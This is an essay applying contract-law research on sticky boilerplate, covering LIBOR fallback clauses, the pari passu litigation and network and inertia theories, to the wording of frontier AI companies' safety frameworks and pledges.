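# How early boilerplate shapes the safety commitments of frontier AI companies

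## What standard terms are, and where AI safety promises are written down

Boilerplate is wording that people reuse across many documents with little or no negotiation. The word comes from the newspaper trade, where suppliers sent small local papers ready-made text on metal plates that looked like the rolled steel used in boilers. Lawyers now use it for the standard terms in loans, leases, merger agreements and the agreements customers accept with a click. Scholars of contract law have studied for decades how such terms spread, and have found that many stay in use long after their users know about the flaws.

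That finding matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the field's written safety promises are new. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, began to publish such promises only in 2023 and drafted many of them quickly. Governments soon added joint pledges and statutes. If AI drafters behave like contract drafters, wording from those first years could outlast the reasons for it.

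### Boilerplate in a shop and in a bank

Anyone who opens an account with a streaming service or an online shop accepts several pages of standard terms. For *Abuse of Contract*, Boyack (2025) read the online terms of one hundred companies in six sectors. Ninety-six disclaimed implied warranties, the basic promises about goods and services that the law adds to a sale unless the seller rules them out. Aldi was the only retailer that didn't, which Boyack suggests may be because it is a German company. Two-thirds of the companies sent disputes to arbitration instead of court, and all one hundred reserved the right to change the terms later without asking the customer. Customers don't negotiate these terms and rarely look at them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, whom Boyack cites, tracked the browsing of more than 48,000 people and found that about one in five hundred opened the terms.

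Contract wording can fail even in finance, where the parties have lawyers. A loan with a floating interest rate needs a benchmark, and for decades the usual one was LIBOR, an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. More than $200 trillion worth of contracts relied on it, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023). After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks did much less of this borrowing, and scandals revealed that some had manipulated the rate. In 2017 the British regulator announced that banks would supply the data only until the end of 2021, though the main dollar rates ultimately continued until June 30, 2023.

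Many contracts had no workable provision for replacing LIBOR. Some had no provision at all. Others required someone to poll banks for quotes or fell back on an earlier LIBOR figure, which might work for a day's interruption but not for the end of the benchmark. Regulators pressed banks to stop using LIBOR. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives, drew up a protocol through which parties could adopt better wording together. A great many did, but enough defective contracts remained that Congress passed a statute in March 2022. The statute replaced LIBOR in those contracts by operation of law and protected those who used the replacement from lawsuits.

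Boilerplate also saves drafting and argument. Dealers founded ISDA in 1985 because a lack of standard terms had slowed the young market in interest-rate swaps. ISDA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025) quotes a court's description of the resulting contract as "probably the most important standard market agreement used in the financial world". But a shared form can also repeat one bad sentence across thousands of documents.

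Scholars define boilerplate differently. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman define it as the part of a contract that stays essentially uniform from deal to deal, as opposed to terms that the parties tailor and that affect the price. They also introduce "precedent" terms, which vary between deals and which the parties negotiate mostly by arguing from what the last few deals contained. In *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, Adams (2014) notes that lawyers increasingly reserve "boilerplate" for general clauses on matters such as interpretation, while some scholars apply it to any standard component of a contract, even if its exact wording varies. The wider sense suits AI companies' safety policies better, because they share many components but few identical sentences. In that respect the policies resemble precedent terms, though no counterparty bargains over them.

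Stickiness is the tendency of a standard term to stay unchanged even when a change would benefit those who use it. An old loan may stay as it is because both sides would have to sign an amendment. Stickiness is more surprising in new contracts, whose drafters could write what they liked. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), Gulati and Scott studied government bonds issued after a court had given an obscure clause an unexpected meaning, and found that in over 90% of them the lawyers made no attempt to clarify it. Gaps can be sticky too. In a draft of *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2019) examined half a million commercial agreements and found that most had no clause saying which court would hear a dispute. In the published article (2021), he reports no evidence that law firms revise their templates when the advantages and drawbacks of omitting the clause change.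 Explanations for stickiness include the value of familiar wording and the incentives of busy law firms. For AI, gaps deserve as much attention as bad clauses, since a promise missing from the first policies may also be missing from later ones.

### Who can change an AI safety promise

The best-known place for such promises is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests its AI models for severe risks and what it does about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains it further. The first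 framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined the pledge later. In December 2025, twelve companies had a published framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks. Regulators now build on them. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks its signatories for similar risk tiers.

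Frameworks are one of several kinds of document in which companies and governments write down what an AI developer must do. The most useful way to distinguish these documents is by who must agree before a drafter can change the wording.

| Kind of text | Who must agree to a change | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company alone | Public criticism, and any law or contract that refers to the policy |
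| Joint pledge | The signatories together, for the shared text | Each signatory can walk away by itself, whatever the others do |
| Contract | Both sides | Other contracts on the same form stay as they were |
| Public licence for a model | The developer, for future releases | Copies already released normally keep their old terms |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislative process |

Every company in Boyack's sample had reserved the right to change its consumer contract without the customer's agreement, which in practice makes the terms similar to a company policy. An AI company's agreement with a customer therefore belongs in the contract row only if it has no such clause. American courts routinely enforce these clauses, but European Union law presumes they are unfair if the contract gives no valid reason for using them.

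One text can also govern another. Under Senate Bill 53, the legislature controls whether a company must have a framework, but the company still writes most of it. The company could therefore weaken a particular threshold without a vote by lawmakers, though it could not abolish the framework. A legislature can also change texts it did not write, as Congress did with LIBOR when it replaced a term in private contracts whose parties had failed to replace it themselves.

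### Strong and weak commitments

A strong commitment names the actor, the trigger and the required action, leaves little discretion, and allows outsiders to check whether the actor has kept it. An invented example:

> If an outside tester finds that a model can break into a power company's control system unaided, the AI company will not release the model until the tester confirms in a public report that the safeguards prevent this.

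A weak commitment leaves the trigger, the action or its own revision to the discretion of the party making it:

> The company may adopt further safeguards where it considers a risk significant, and may update this policy as its understanding develops.

A company could release almost anything without breaking the weak sentence, but people would be able to tell if it broke the strong one, because the trigger and the condition for release both depend on someone outside the company.

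Real clauses tend to fall in between. In passages that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI stated flatly that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The actor and the action are clear, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is clearly weak.

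All twelve policies in METR's comparison had provisions for updating them, with good reason, since nobody in 2023 could list every danger of a model that did not yet exist. But the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, whom Boyack quotes, points out that a party that can modify a deal at will "can modify its way out of the obligations". By that test, every company policy is weak in one respect, however firm its individual sentences. It is more informative to compare clauses within such policies, or to compare a policy with a text that the company cannot edit alone.

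The strength of a promise in this sense is a poor guide to how much safety it provides. A company could bind itself firmly to something trivial, such as publishing a report every January. Another could take great care under a policy full of "may" and "where appropriate", but outsiders could not hold it to that care if its management or finances changed.

### Words, structure and obligation

People who say that an early text "stuck" may mean that its exact words survived, that later documents kept its structure, or that the level of obligation stayed the same. Some of these can easily persist while others change. If "will not release" in the strong sentence above were replaced with "does not intend to release", nearly every word would survive, along with the structure of tester, trigger and public report, but the obligation would be gone. A company could also rewrite its entire framework,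 rename every threshold, and keep the same obligations.

Researchers who study contracts have met the same difficulty. The bond clause that Gulati and Scott studied was a standard part of the contracts, but Adams notes that its wording varied considerably between countries' bonds. Counting identical sentences would have missed much of what those contracts had in common.

The frameworks in METR's comparison show a similar pattern. All twelve included safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. Companies name these thresholds differently. Google calls them "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon calls them "Critical Capability Thresholds". The obligations differ more, since only eight of the twelve frameworks set out conditions for halting the development of a model. The comparison covers many companies at one date, so it is evidence of a common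 outline but cannot show whether that outline has persisted. The common outline also doesn't prove that companies copied one another. Companies with similar products and worries might have arrived at it separately, and those that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to produce the same kind of document.

### Lock-in and preference

The text alone does not show why a term persists. It may persist because the early wording is hard to abandon, which is called lock-in, or because users still prefer it. In *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Choi and Gulati tested this distinction on government bonds issued between 1995 and early 2004. They found evidence that standardisation can lead parties to adopt provisions "not necessarily out of preference". They also found that the standard could change, though not quickly or simply.

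A single paragraph of an ordinary consumer contract often contains both kinds of persistence. Arbel and Toler (2020), in *ALL-CAPS*, found at least one block of capital letters in three-quarters of the consumer contracts they collected from the largest American companies. The capitals are meant to alert the reader, but they did not appreciably improve consent in the paper's experiments. Romano, Rose and Sotis (2026), in *Color Helps Consumers Notice and Understand Contract Terms*, also found that capitals were ineffective and that colour worked much better, though capitals remained the prevailing approach. A company has little reason to abandon them, because courts often refuse to enforce a warranty disclaimer that is not in capitals. The company keeps the disclaimer itself because it saves the company money, and would include it even in a contract written from scratch.

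One way to tell lock-in from preference is to see whether people change a term once changing it becomes easy. If a trade body supplies better wording and everyone adopts it, the old term was probably locked in, but if nobody does, users may have preferred the old one. A company can already change its own policy easily in one sense, because nobody else has to consent. When a loose clause survives several editions of such a policy, preference is therefore the first explanation to consider. But a company may keep a firm clause it regrets because the edit would be public, and the criticism could hurt it more than keeping the promise. That would also be lock-in, though of a kind that people worried about AI risk would welcome.

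So the contract research doesn't settle how early wording affects AI safety commitments. Early wording might entrench weak commitments, with vague clauses surviving even after both companies and governments would gain from better ones. It might entrench strong commitments that their authors would now prefer to escape. Or it might entrench neither, and the wording would change whenever the interests of those who control it change.

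## Why standard terms spread and why they persist

The simplest explanation for a widespread term is that it suits nearly everyone who uses it. Well-advised parties have good reason to write the contract that leaves them best off together, so economists of company law have tended to treat common terms as good terms. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, agree that most standard terms work reasonably well but point to several in corporate bonds that do not, such as the usual clauses on early repayment and on takeovers. Scholars disagree about why drafters leave such terms alone. The answer matters for AI because what would dislodge a bad clause depends on which explanation is right, and some explanations hardly apply to a document that one company writes by itself.

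### Terms that gain value from use

A term can become more valuable because many firms use it, regardless of its content. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) divides this added value into learning benefits and network benefits. Learning benefits come from past use. Earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on the wording, and investors know how to price it. Network benefits come from other firms using the term during the same years. Lawyers stay practised in it, analysts keep following it, and new rulings clear up doubts while the contract is still in force. Early users give later ones learning benefits and get nothing back, while all current users give one another network benefits.

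These benefits can keep a poor term in use. A good term may become outdated but still work well enough that nobody bothers to replace it, or a term may be poor from the start and become standard anyway. A term may also suit most firms while a minority keep using it even though they would do better with a different one if enough of them switched together.

One of Kahan and Klausner's examples is the event-risk covenant, a promise that protects a company's bondholders against the effects of a takeover. The standard remedy let holders sell the bond back to the company at face value. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* also cites this remedy as a seemingly inferior term that persisted. Face value is a crude measure of a holder's loss. Suppose interest rates have fallen since the company issued a $100 bond, which now trades at $110. If a takeover drives the price down to $102, the holder has lost $8,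 but the right to sell at $100 is worthless. If rates had risen instead and the bond traded at $90, the same right would give the holder a $10 profit. Kahan and Klausner found that investment banks did a little to coordinate drafting between firms and that law firms did not.

The covenants are good evidence that a standard term can be poor, but weaker evidence that network benefits kept it in use. Korobkin (1998) reports in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation* that the legal scholars Lemley and McGowan doubt such benefits are large. They argue that a precise clause gains little from another court ruling, and that a flexible one stays unclear even after several. If network benefits explain why terms stick, terms that courts and investors ignore should hardly stick, and a term should become easier to change as others stop using it. The missing court clauses that Nyarko studied don't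 fit these predictions well. Companies in the same industry differed on whether to name a court, and a single company often named one in some contracts but not in others. Law firms kept their templates even though the market had no common standard.

### A model with twenty firms

In an invented example of the network argument, twenty firms use the same term. It is worth 10 to each firm, plus 0.5 for every other firm that uses it, so each gets 10 + (19 × 0.5) = 19.5. A better term is worth 14, plus the same 0.5 for every other user, and costs 2 to adopt. A firm that switches alone loses its network benefits and gets 14 − 2 = 12, so it keeps the old term, even though each firm would get 12 + 9.5 = 21.5 if all twenty switched.

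If *k* other firms have already switched, the next firm gets 12 + 0.5*k* by switching and 10 + 0.5(19 − *k*) by staying. Switching is better when *k* is greater than 7.5, so at least eight others must switch first.

| Other firms that have switched | Payoff from staying | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 12 |
| 7 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 10 | 21.5 |

The firms can therefore stay with the worse term indefinitely, even when they all know about the better one. If eight of them agreed to switch, each would still get only 15.5 at first, less than the 19.5 it had before, and would gain only once others followed. The firms need a reason to expect one another to switch, and a public act such as a trade body's model clause can give them one.

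Without the network benefit, the problem disappears, because a firm gets 12 by switching alone and 10 by staying, so it switches at once. Learning benefits cause a different problem. Suppose courts have ruled on the old term, which adds 3 to its value. Each firm now gets 22.5 if all stay and 21.5 if all switch, so even a perfectly coordinated group would keep the old wording until the new wording had a record of its own, which it will never get if everyone waits.

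In this model, a "better" term is one that is better for the firms that draft it, and effects on the public aren't counted. Suppose the firms are AI companies, the old term is a promise to hold back an AI model until certain safeguards are ready, and the new term lets each company decide when to release. The companies gain from the looser term because they can sell their AI models sooner. With the same numbers, network benefits now help keep the strong promise in place. No company wants to loosen it first, but once eight have done so, the rest gain by following. Without network benefits, a single company loosens its promise as soon as the savings outweigh the burden of making the edit, including any public criticism.

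Companies probably get modest network benefits from having similar safety policies. Regulators and outside testers may find such policies easier to compare, but investors don't trade them as they trade bonds.

### The cost of drafting and the cost of asking

The time it takes to write and negotiate new wording does not seem to be the main reason standard terms persist. If it were, drafters would neglect trivial clauses and fix the ones with a lot of money at stake. Nyarko found that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars lacked a clause choosing a court, though he estimates that adding one costs less than $5,000 in lawyers' time. He bases this estimate on a 2013 survey by the American Bar Association, in which 59% of respondents said their company allotted less than an hour to negotiating how to resolve disputes.

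Failing to specify a court can be expensive. The American phone company Sprint signed agreements with regional partners that named the governing law but no court. When Sprint announced a merger with a competitor in 2004, partners sued in Delaware and Illinois. The litigation became so complex and costly that Sprint ended it by buying eight of its ten partners, one of them for $4.3 billion.

Having to ask for a change may deter people more than having to draft it, because the request reveals something about the person who makes it. The economist Kathryn Spier gave the example of an athlete who wants a contract that still pays him if he is injured. The clause could suit both sides, since the athlete fears the risk more than the team does and would accept lower pay in return. But if few contracts contain it, the team may infer that he is prone to injury and cut his pay by more than the clause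 is worth, so he doesn't ask for it.

*On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar and Pottow, 2006) reverses the example. Suppose injury clauses are standard and the athlete offers to give his up. The offer may suggest that he is robust, but the team may also worry that he doesn't intend to play hard. Ben-Shahar and Pottow attribute this worry to fear of the unknown. People who deal with strangers find conventional behaviour reassuring, and treat a departure from the default as a danger sign even when it appears to favour them. By "default" they mean whatever applies if the parties agree nothing else, whether it comes from the law or from trade practice. Departures become less alarming as they become more common, so once some parties abandon a default, others should abandon it faster and faster.

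Ben-Shahar and Pottow compared employment contracts in California and Virginia. Employers in both states can by default dismiss workers without giving a reason, but the states' courts interpret employment contracts differently. If employers simply chose the rule that suited them, the share who contracted out of the default should have differed between the states, but it did not. Sakai (坂井, 2009) reviewed the article in a Japanese labour journal, under the title *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響*, and considers the theory more valuable than this test because the data are limited.

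Practitioners disagree about how much signalling matters. The senior drafters and company lawyers whom Nyarko interviewed called it an "academic" concern. But the more than one hundred officials interviewed for *If Boilerplate Could Talk* (2019), who were responsible for the bonds of twenty-eight countries, seemed willing to give up useful terms to avoid negative signals and keep their bonds easy to trade. The difference may be that two companies negotiating a merger can explain an unusual clause to each other, whereas a government selling bonds to many investors has less chance to do so. An AI company that edits a published safety policy is in the same position as the government, so even a harmless correction may look like a retreat from its commitments.

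But defaults do not always hold. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that when people find it hard to learn which option is better, they may abandon a default without knowing whether they should. Banks have also found ways to move customers off defaults that policymakers chose. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people's readiness to accept a default depended partly on how closely their interests matched those of whoever set it. A protective default is therefore probably least secure when someone with a strong reason to oppose it can influence the choice.

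### Lawyers who bear the risk of change

Companies usually have lawyers draft their contracts, and the lawyers' interests differ from the companies'. Kahan and Klausner quote John Maynard Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". They point out that a lawyer gets little credit for a clause that works, because the problem it solves looks obvious once it has happened. A lawyer whose novel clause fails may lose the client or face a malpractice suit, while one whose standard clause fails can share the blame with everyone else who used it.

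Kahan and Klausner also use a model from the economist Jeffrey Zwiebel to predict which lawyers will innovate anyway. Lawyers with secure reputations can survive a failure, and bad lawyers have little to lose, so both are more likely to innovate than the large group in between, who should tend to use the standard form. Kahan and Klausner offer this as a hypothesis and make no claim about how common the problem is.

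Nyarko gives an example from 2007, when the consulting group Huron bought three companies for between $30 million and $65 million each. A different law firm represented each seller, but the same firm represented Huron in all three deals, and the contracts looked almost identical. None of them named a court to hear disputes. Across Nyarko's sample, the final contract nearly always matched the first draft on this point, and the habits of the firm that received the draft made no measurable difference. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott also blame the economics of large law firms for lawyers' failure to clarify a bond clause.

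If lawyers' incentives are the cause, a clause should change when a client changes law firms, even if the client's business stays the same. This explanation applies less well to a safety policy that a company's own staff write and its managers approve. But an employee who proposes deleting a promise may still fear being blamed if something later goes wrong.

### Attachment to the form on the table

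The power of the first draft also has a psychological explanation. Korobkin's inertia theory argues that negotiators favour whatever will apply if they do nothing. He tested it on law students, who advised an imaginary delivery company on the value of two terms that favoured it. One limited the company's liability for late packages, and the other excused it from performing the contract if unforeseen events made that impracticable. Some students learned that the term would apply unless the company agreed to give it up, and stated the lowest payment it should accept for doing so. Others learned that the company would have to bargain for the term, and stated the most it should pay.

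| Term and starting point | Average value if the company already has the term | Average value if it must bargain for it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability limit, legal default | $6.96 per package | $4.46 per package |
| Liability limit, trade association's form | $7.24 per package | $4.08 per package |
| Excuse, legal default | $188,000 | $56,000 |
| Excuse, default that the law had recently reversed | $139,000 | $31,000 |
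| Excuse, default that most of the industry contracts around | $63,000 | $20,000 |

Korobkin gave the students the alternative wording, so drafting costs cannot explain the gaps. Learning benefits cannot easily explain them either, because students favoured the new default even when the law had recently reversed the rule and all past experience was with the old one. They also favoured the default when most of the industry had abandoned it, although both learning and network benefits then favoured the alternative. The trade association's form had about the same effect as a legal rule, so a private organisation can apparently create this attachment by supplying the starting text.

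The groups were small, at 18 to 33 students each, and Korobkin concedes that practising lawyers may pay more attention to the advantages of common terms.

Korobkin attributes the attachment to fear of regret. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about two investors. One switched shares, and the other considered switching but didn't. Each would have been $1,200 better off with the opposite choice. Of the readers, 92% thought the investor who switched would feel more regret. Korobkin also found that the preference for inaction disappeared when negotiators were certain of each choice's consequences. On this theory, negotiators should be reluctant to change a clause when the consequences are uncertain, even if only one company uses it.

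Early numbers can similarly influence later ones. Kahan and Klausner describe a study in which students estimated the probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The average estimate was 19.1% among students given no prompt, 10.8% among those first asked whether the probability was above or below 1%, and 25.7% among those first asked the same question about 90%. The first company to publish a capability threshold may influence other companies' thresholds in the same way, even if it chose its own hastily.

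### Persistence that is only preference

Scholars looking for stickiness can see it in terms that persist only because the parties are content with them. Government bond contracts usually send disputes to courts in New York or England, and relatively few provide for arbitration. Governments and investors may simply prefer courts. The more common explanation is that the court clause is boilerplate and survives even among parties who would rather arbitrate, but these contracts vary more than would be expected if that were true, which suggests that drafters can change them when they want to.

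A trade body's model clause can help to separate lock-in from preference, because it makes a term easier to change while the parties' interests stay the same. A court ruling can provide the reverse test by making a term riskier to keep. If parties still keep it, something other than preference is probably the reason.

Nyarko tested whether clients chose law firms because they liked their templates, which would mean the templates reflected the clients' preferences. He studied clients who had to find new lawyers after several firms collapsed, and found no evidence that they looked for firms with the most beneficial forms.

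Asking users whether they like a term is less reliable, because what people start with can shape what they prefer. Kahan and Klausner cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers. One group had reliable but fairly expensive power, and the other had less reliable power at rates 30% lower. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the other group's. Both groups could truthfully have said they were satisfied, so it would be more informative to know what they would have chosen from a different starting point.

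The timing of edits may be the best evidence about company safety policies, particularly whether a company rewrites its firm promises once they become hard to keep.

The table applies the explanations to the kinds of text that contain AI safety promises. "Loose" means an explanation gives little reason to expect early wording to last.

| Explanation | Company policy | Joint pledge | Contract | Public licence | Statute |
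|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and network benefits | Loose | Sticky until several signatories move | Sticky on a common form | Sticky if many developers use it | Sticky once courts have ruled |
| Drafting cost | Loose | Sticky, since signatories must agree | Loose at first, sticky after signing | Loose for new releases | Sticky |
| Fear of a bad signal or an unfamiliar term | Sticky if outsiders watch for edits | Sticky | Sticky between strangers | Sticky if users distrust new terms | Loose |
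| Lawyers' incentives | Mostly loose | Mostly loose | Sticky | Sticky if lawyers reuse a form | Mostly loose |
| Attachment to the first draft | Sticky if each edition starts from the last | Sticky if new pledges start from old ones | Sticky, to the first drafter's advantage | Sticky if developers start from an older licence | Sticky if bills start from earlier laws |
| Preference alone | Changes with the company's interests | Changes when the signatories want it to | Changes when both sides gain | Changes when the developer gains | Changes when a majority wants it to |

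## A misunderstood clause in government bonds

Courts in Brussels and New York interpreted a standard clause in government bonds in a way that most of the market thought was wrong. After each ruling, elite lawyers kept putting the same clause into new bonds for years, even though they knew about the problem and the loans were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a pari passu clause, from the Latin for "in equal step", a government promises that a bond will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) explains that the promise makes sense when a company borrows. If the company goes bankrupt, secured lenders are paid first, and lenders of equal rank then share what is left in proportion to their claims. But no court can liquidate a country, so a government's lenders are never repaid this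 way. Another standard clause, the negative pledge, already restricts the government from offering its assets to later lenders as security. Eminent practitioners acknowledged in the 1990s that they didn't know what the pari passu clause added. It still appeared in 94.5% of the unsecured government bonds in the paper's sample from that decade, and in 99.6% of those from 2000 onwards.

### The Brussels ruling

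*Pari Passu and a Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices* (Bratton, 2004) traces the dispute to 1983, when Peru guaranteed foreign loans to two Peruvian banks. Peru later defaulted, and in 1996 most of the lenders agreed to exchange their claims for new bonds that paid less. Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought some of the old debt at a steep discount, refused. When Peru prepared to pay the lenders who had accepted, Elliott asked a court in Brussels to block the money at Euroclear, the clearing house that handled the payments. The court granted the request on September 26, 2000, after hearing only Elliott's side.

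Elliott's expert was the law professor Andreas Lowenfeld. According to *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the opening chapter of Gulati and Scott's book on the case, he had "no difficulty" understanding the clause. He wrote that someone who has borrowed from Tom, Dick and Harry can't pay Tom and Dick in full and leave Harry whatever remains. A borrower who owes them $50,000 in total and has $30,000 must pay all three on the same basis, or 60 cents on the dollar.

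This reading turned a promise about rank into one about payment, which gave great power to any lender who refused a deal. Suppose a government owes $100 to each of ten lenders, and nine agree to accept $60. If the clause concerns only rank, the government can pay the nine and leave the tenth to sue. Such lawsuits had seldom produced any money. Under Lowenfeld's reading, the tenth lender can block the $540 owed to the other nine until it also gets a share. Lenders who foresee this have less reason to accept $60.

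Peru settled because it feared defaulting on its new bonds, and Elliott made a large profit. Market participants were aghast because the same tactic could wreck any future attempt to reduce a country's debts. This reading of the clause also conflicted with ordinary practice, since governments in financial trouble often keep paying important creditors such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) while leaving other debts unpaid.

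The ruling was an interpretive shock, an event, such as a court decision, that gives a standard term a meaning its users did not expect. According to standard theory, drafters should then fix the term in their next contract.

### Why the lawyers left it alone

*The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* reports that over 90% of contracts left the clause unclarified. Such persistence is hard to study statistically, because when nothing changes there is nothing to correlate with possible causes. Gulati and Scott therefore asked more than 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris, and compared their answers with existing theories and with the bonds themselves. Some lawyers feared that new wording would lead courts to apply the Brussels reading to older bonds that still had the old wording. Others believed that investors would pay less for a bond with an altered clause. Gulati and Scott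 checked the first belief against case law and the second against bond prices.

They concluded that no existing economic or psychological theory of stickiness, including those based on the benefits of standardisation, explained what they had found. Instead they blamed the way large law firms work. The firms spend little on research they can't bill to a client, and their litigators seldom work with the lawyers who draft contracts. A lawyer who corrects the clause in a new bond may also have to explain the correction to clients whose older bonds still contain the flaw. The book's title comes from a lawyer who said a junior colleague could produce one of these contracts in three and a half minutes with the firm's software.

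Adams finds this explanation too narrow. In 2005 only 16% of American lawyers in private practice worked at firms with more than a hundred lawyers, yet contracts from small firms and company legal departments have the same kinds of defects. Drafting software should also make a bad clause easier to correct, as Gulati and Scott acknowledge. Adams blames copying in general, because drafters start from an old contract and assume that whatever seemed to work before will work again. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. His account explains well how a flaw can go unnoticed, but it's less convincing for a flaw that everyone in the market was discussing.

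The interviewers asked roughly two dozen of the most senior lawyers why they hadn't changed the clause, and nearly all answered with stories about where it came from. One compared the search for its origin to the search for the Holy Grail. The most common story was that the clause had once stopped governments from reserving customs duties or other revenue for favoured lenders. Some lawyers thought it dated from the age of gunboat diplomacy, when foreign navies might force a defaulting country into something like receivership. Others admitted that their profession had copied it from company bonds by mistake when the market revived in the late 1980s.

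Weidemaier and colleagues tested the stories on more than 1,300 bond documents dating from 1823 to 2010. The story about copying fails because 28 of the 30 unsecured bonds in the sample from the 1960s already had the clause. Several of the law firms that supposedly copied it from company bonds had also handled earlier government bonds and could have used those instead. The same 28 bonds count against the best-known scholarly account, in which the lawyers Lee Buchheit and Jeremiah Pam argued that the clause entered unsecured lending in the early 1970s and protected lenders against local laws such as one in the Philippines that gave priority to notarised debts. Weidemaier and colleagues found some truth in each story, but none adequately explained the clause's origin or meaning.

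To show that a court has misread a clause, a lawyer needs evidence of what the clause was supposed to mean. Because the history of this clause was missing, there was almost no such evidence.

### New York, and a return to the oldest wording

NML Capital, a fund that had refused Argentina's debt restructuring, sued Argentina in federal court in New York. On December 7, 2011, the court reached a result similar to the Brussels ruling, which lawyers had until then been able to dismiss as a mistake that a better court would correct. The appeals court agreed in 2012, and remarked a year later that governments and lenders were free to write the clause differently in future. The *Financial Times* alone covered the case in more than a hundred articles and blog posts.

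Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, tracked the clause through 691 bond offerings by 90 issuers between June 2011 and December 2016 and found four versions of it. The New York courts had emphasized the word "payment", which appeared in Argentina's version but not in the oldest one. The table gives each version's share of offerings and the risk that a holdout, a lender who refuses a restructuring, could use that version to block payments to others.

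| Version | What the government promises | Holdout risk | Share in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equally (the oldest) | The bond ranks equally with other foreign debt | Low | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Rank equally in payment (Argentina's) | The bond ranks equally "in right of payment" | Medium before the ruling, high after it | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Pay equally | The government will also pay such debts proportionally | High | Rare | Rare |
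| Subject to local law | One of the other three promises, except where the country's mandatory law overrides it | Lowest | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Nearly all changes to the clause's core wording came in or after October 2014. Only three issuers altered it before then. Some others kept the wording but added an explanation elsewhere in the documents. Of the issuers with Argentina's version, 23.8% warned investors that a court might misread the clause, and 19.1% stated how they understood it. Countries that had recently defaulted were more likely to add these explanations, even though none of them had started with Argentina's version.

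The lawyers gave four reasons for waiting. Nobody wanted to go first, because investors value uniform bonds. Some hoped a higher court would reverse the ruling. Many governments had large amounts of old debt, and a new clause could make the old one look more dangerous. Finally, the officials and bankers who issue a bond have usually moved to other jobs by the time the country can't pay.

In October 2014 the leading people in the market met three times. Officials attended sessions on the clause at the annual meeting of the World Bank and the IMF, and a small group of New York lawyers met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to agree on a plan. At Columbia Law School, two of the paper's authors gathered the main law firms to find out why they still hadn't changed the clause. The researchers may have unintentionally helped end the delay they were studying. The IMF and the market's trade association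 also recommended revising the clause that year. Together, the meetings and recommendations were a coordination event, in which many drafters learn at once that others will change. Issuers then moved quickly to the oldest wording.

This timing weakens the explanation in Gulati and Scott's book. The business model of large law firms didn't change in October 2014, but the same kinds of firms now revised the clause. Fear of going first therefore seems to have mattered more than Gulati and Scott allowed, which is closer to the network explanation they rejected. The meetings may not have been the only cause, since lawyers hoping for a higher court to step in had by then waited almost three years.

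Pressure from the IMF may also explain why governments changed the clause. The IMF published reports on which countries had adopted the approved wording, and it had reason to worry that holdouts would disrupt its lending. But in twelve cases issuers deleted the words that made the clause subject to their own law, giving up their best protection against holdouts. Choi and colleagues consider this inconsistent with IMF pressure, unless the IMF cared more about uniformity than about reducing the risk from holdouts.

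The governments themselves apparently cared a lot about uniformity. In the interviews for *If Boilerplate Could Talk*, debt officials linked their reluctance to change non-financial terms to the need to follow a "market standard". Once they could describe a term as standard for their own country's debt or for similar borrowers, they often seemed to care less about its content. Investors also focused on whether a term was standard and engaged little with its substance. If both sides think this way, a bad clause will stay in use until the standard changes, and even a useful variant may disappear when it does.

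### Accidental variation and dormant defects

The wording of the pari passu clause became more varied even though drafters copied it. Before the 1990s, nearly every version promised only equal rank. Riskier versions then spread, although no court had yet ruled on the point. In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), Choi, Gulati and Scott describe how this can happen. People repeat a term by rote until they no longer know what it means, and drafters then add legal phrases that nobody has a reason to check. The result can be a "black hole", a term that has lost its meaning and in which random changes appear and persist.

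Scholars have disagreed about whether the changes were random. In 2010 Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati took the drift towards riskier wording as evidence that lawyers were tailoring the clause, and noted that the drift favoured creditors. In 2017 Scott and Gulati, writing with Choi, concluded that the variation was mostly accidental. Their paper cites Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem, who have argued that governments may rationally choose different levels of exposure to holdouts, because a country that can't easily escape its debts has more reason to be careful with money.

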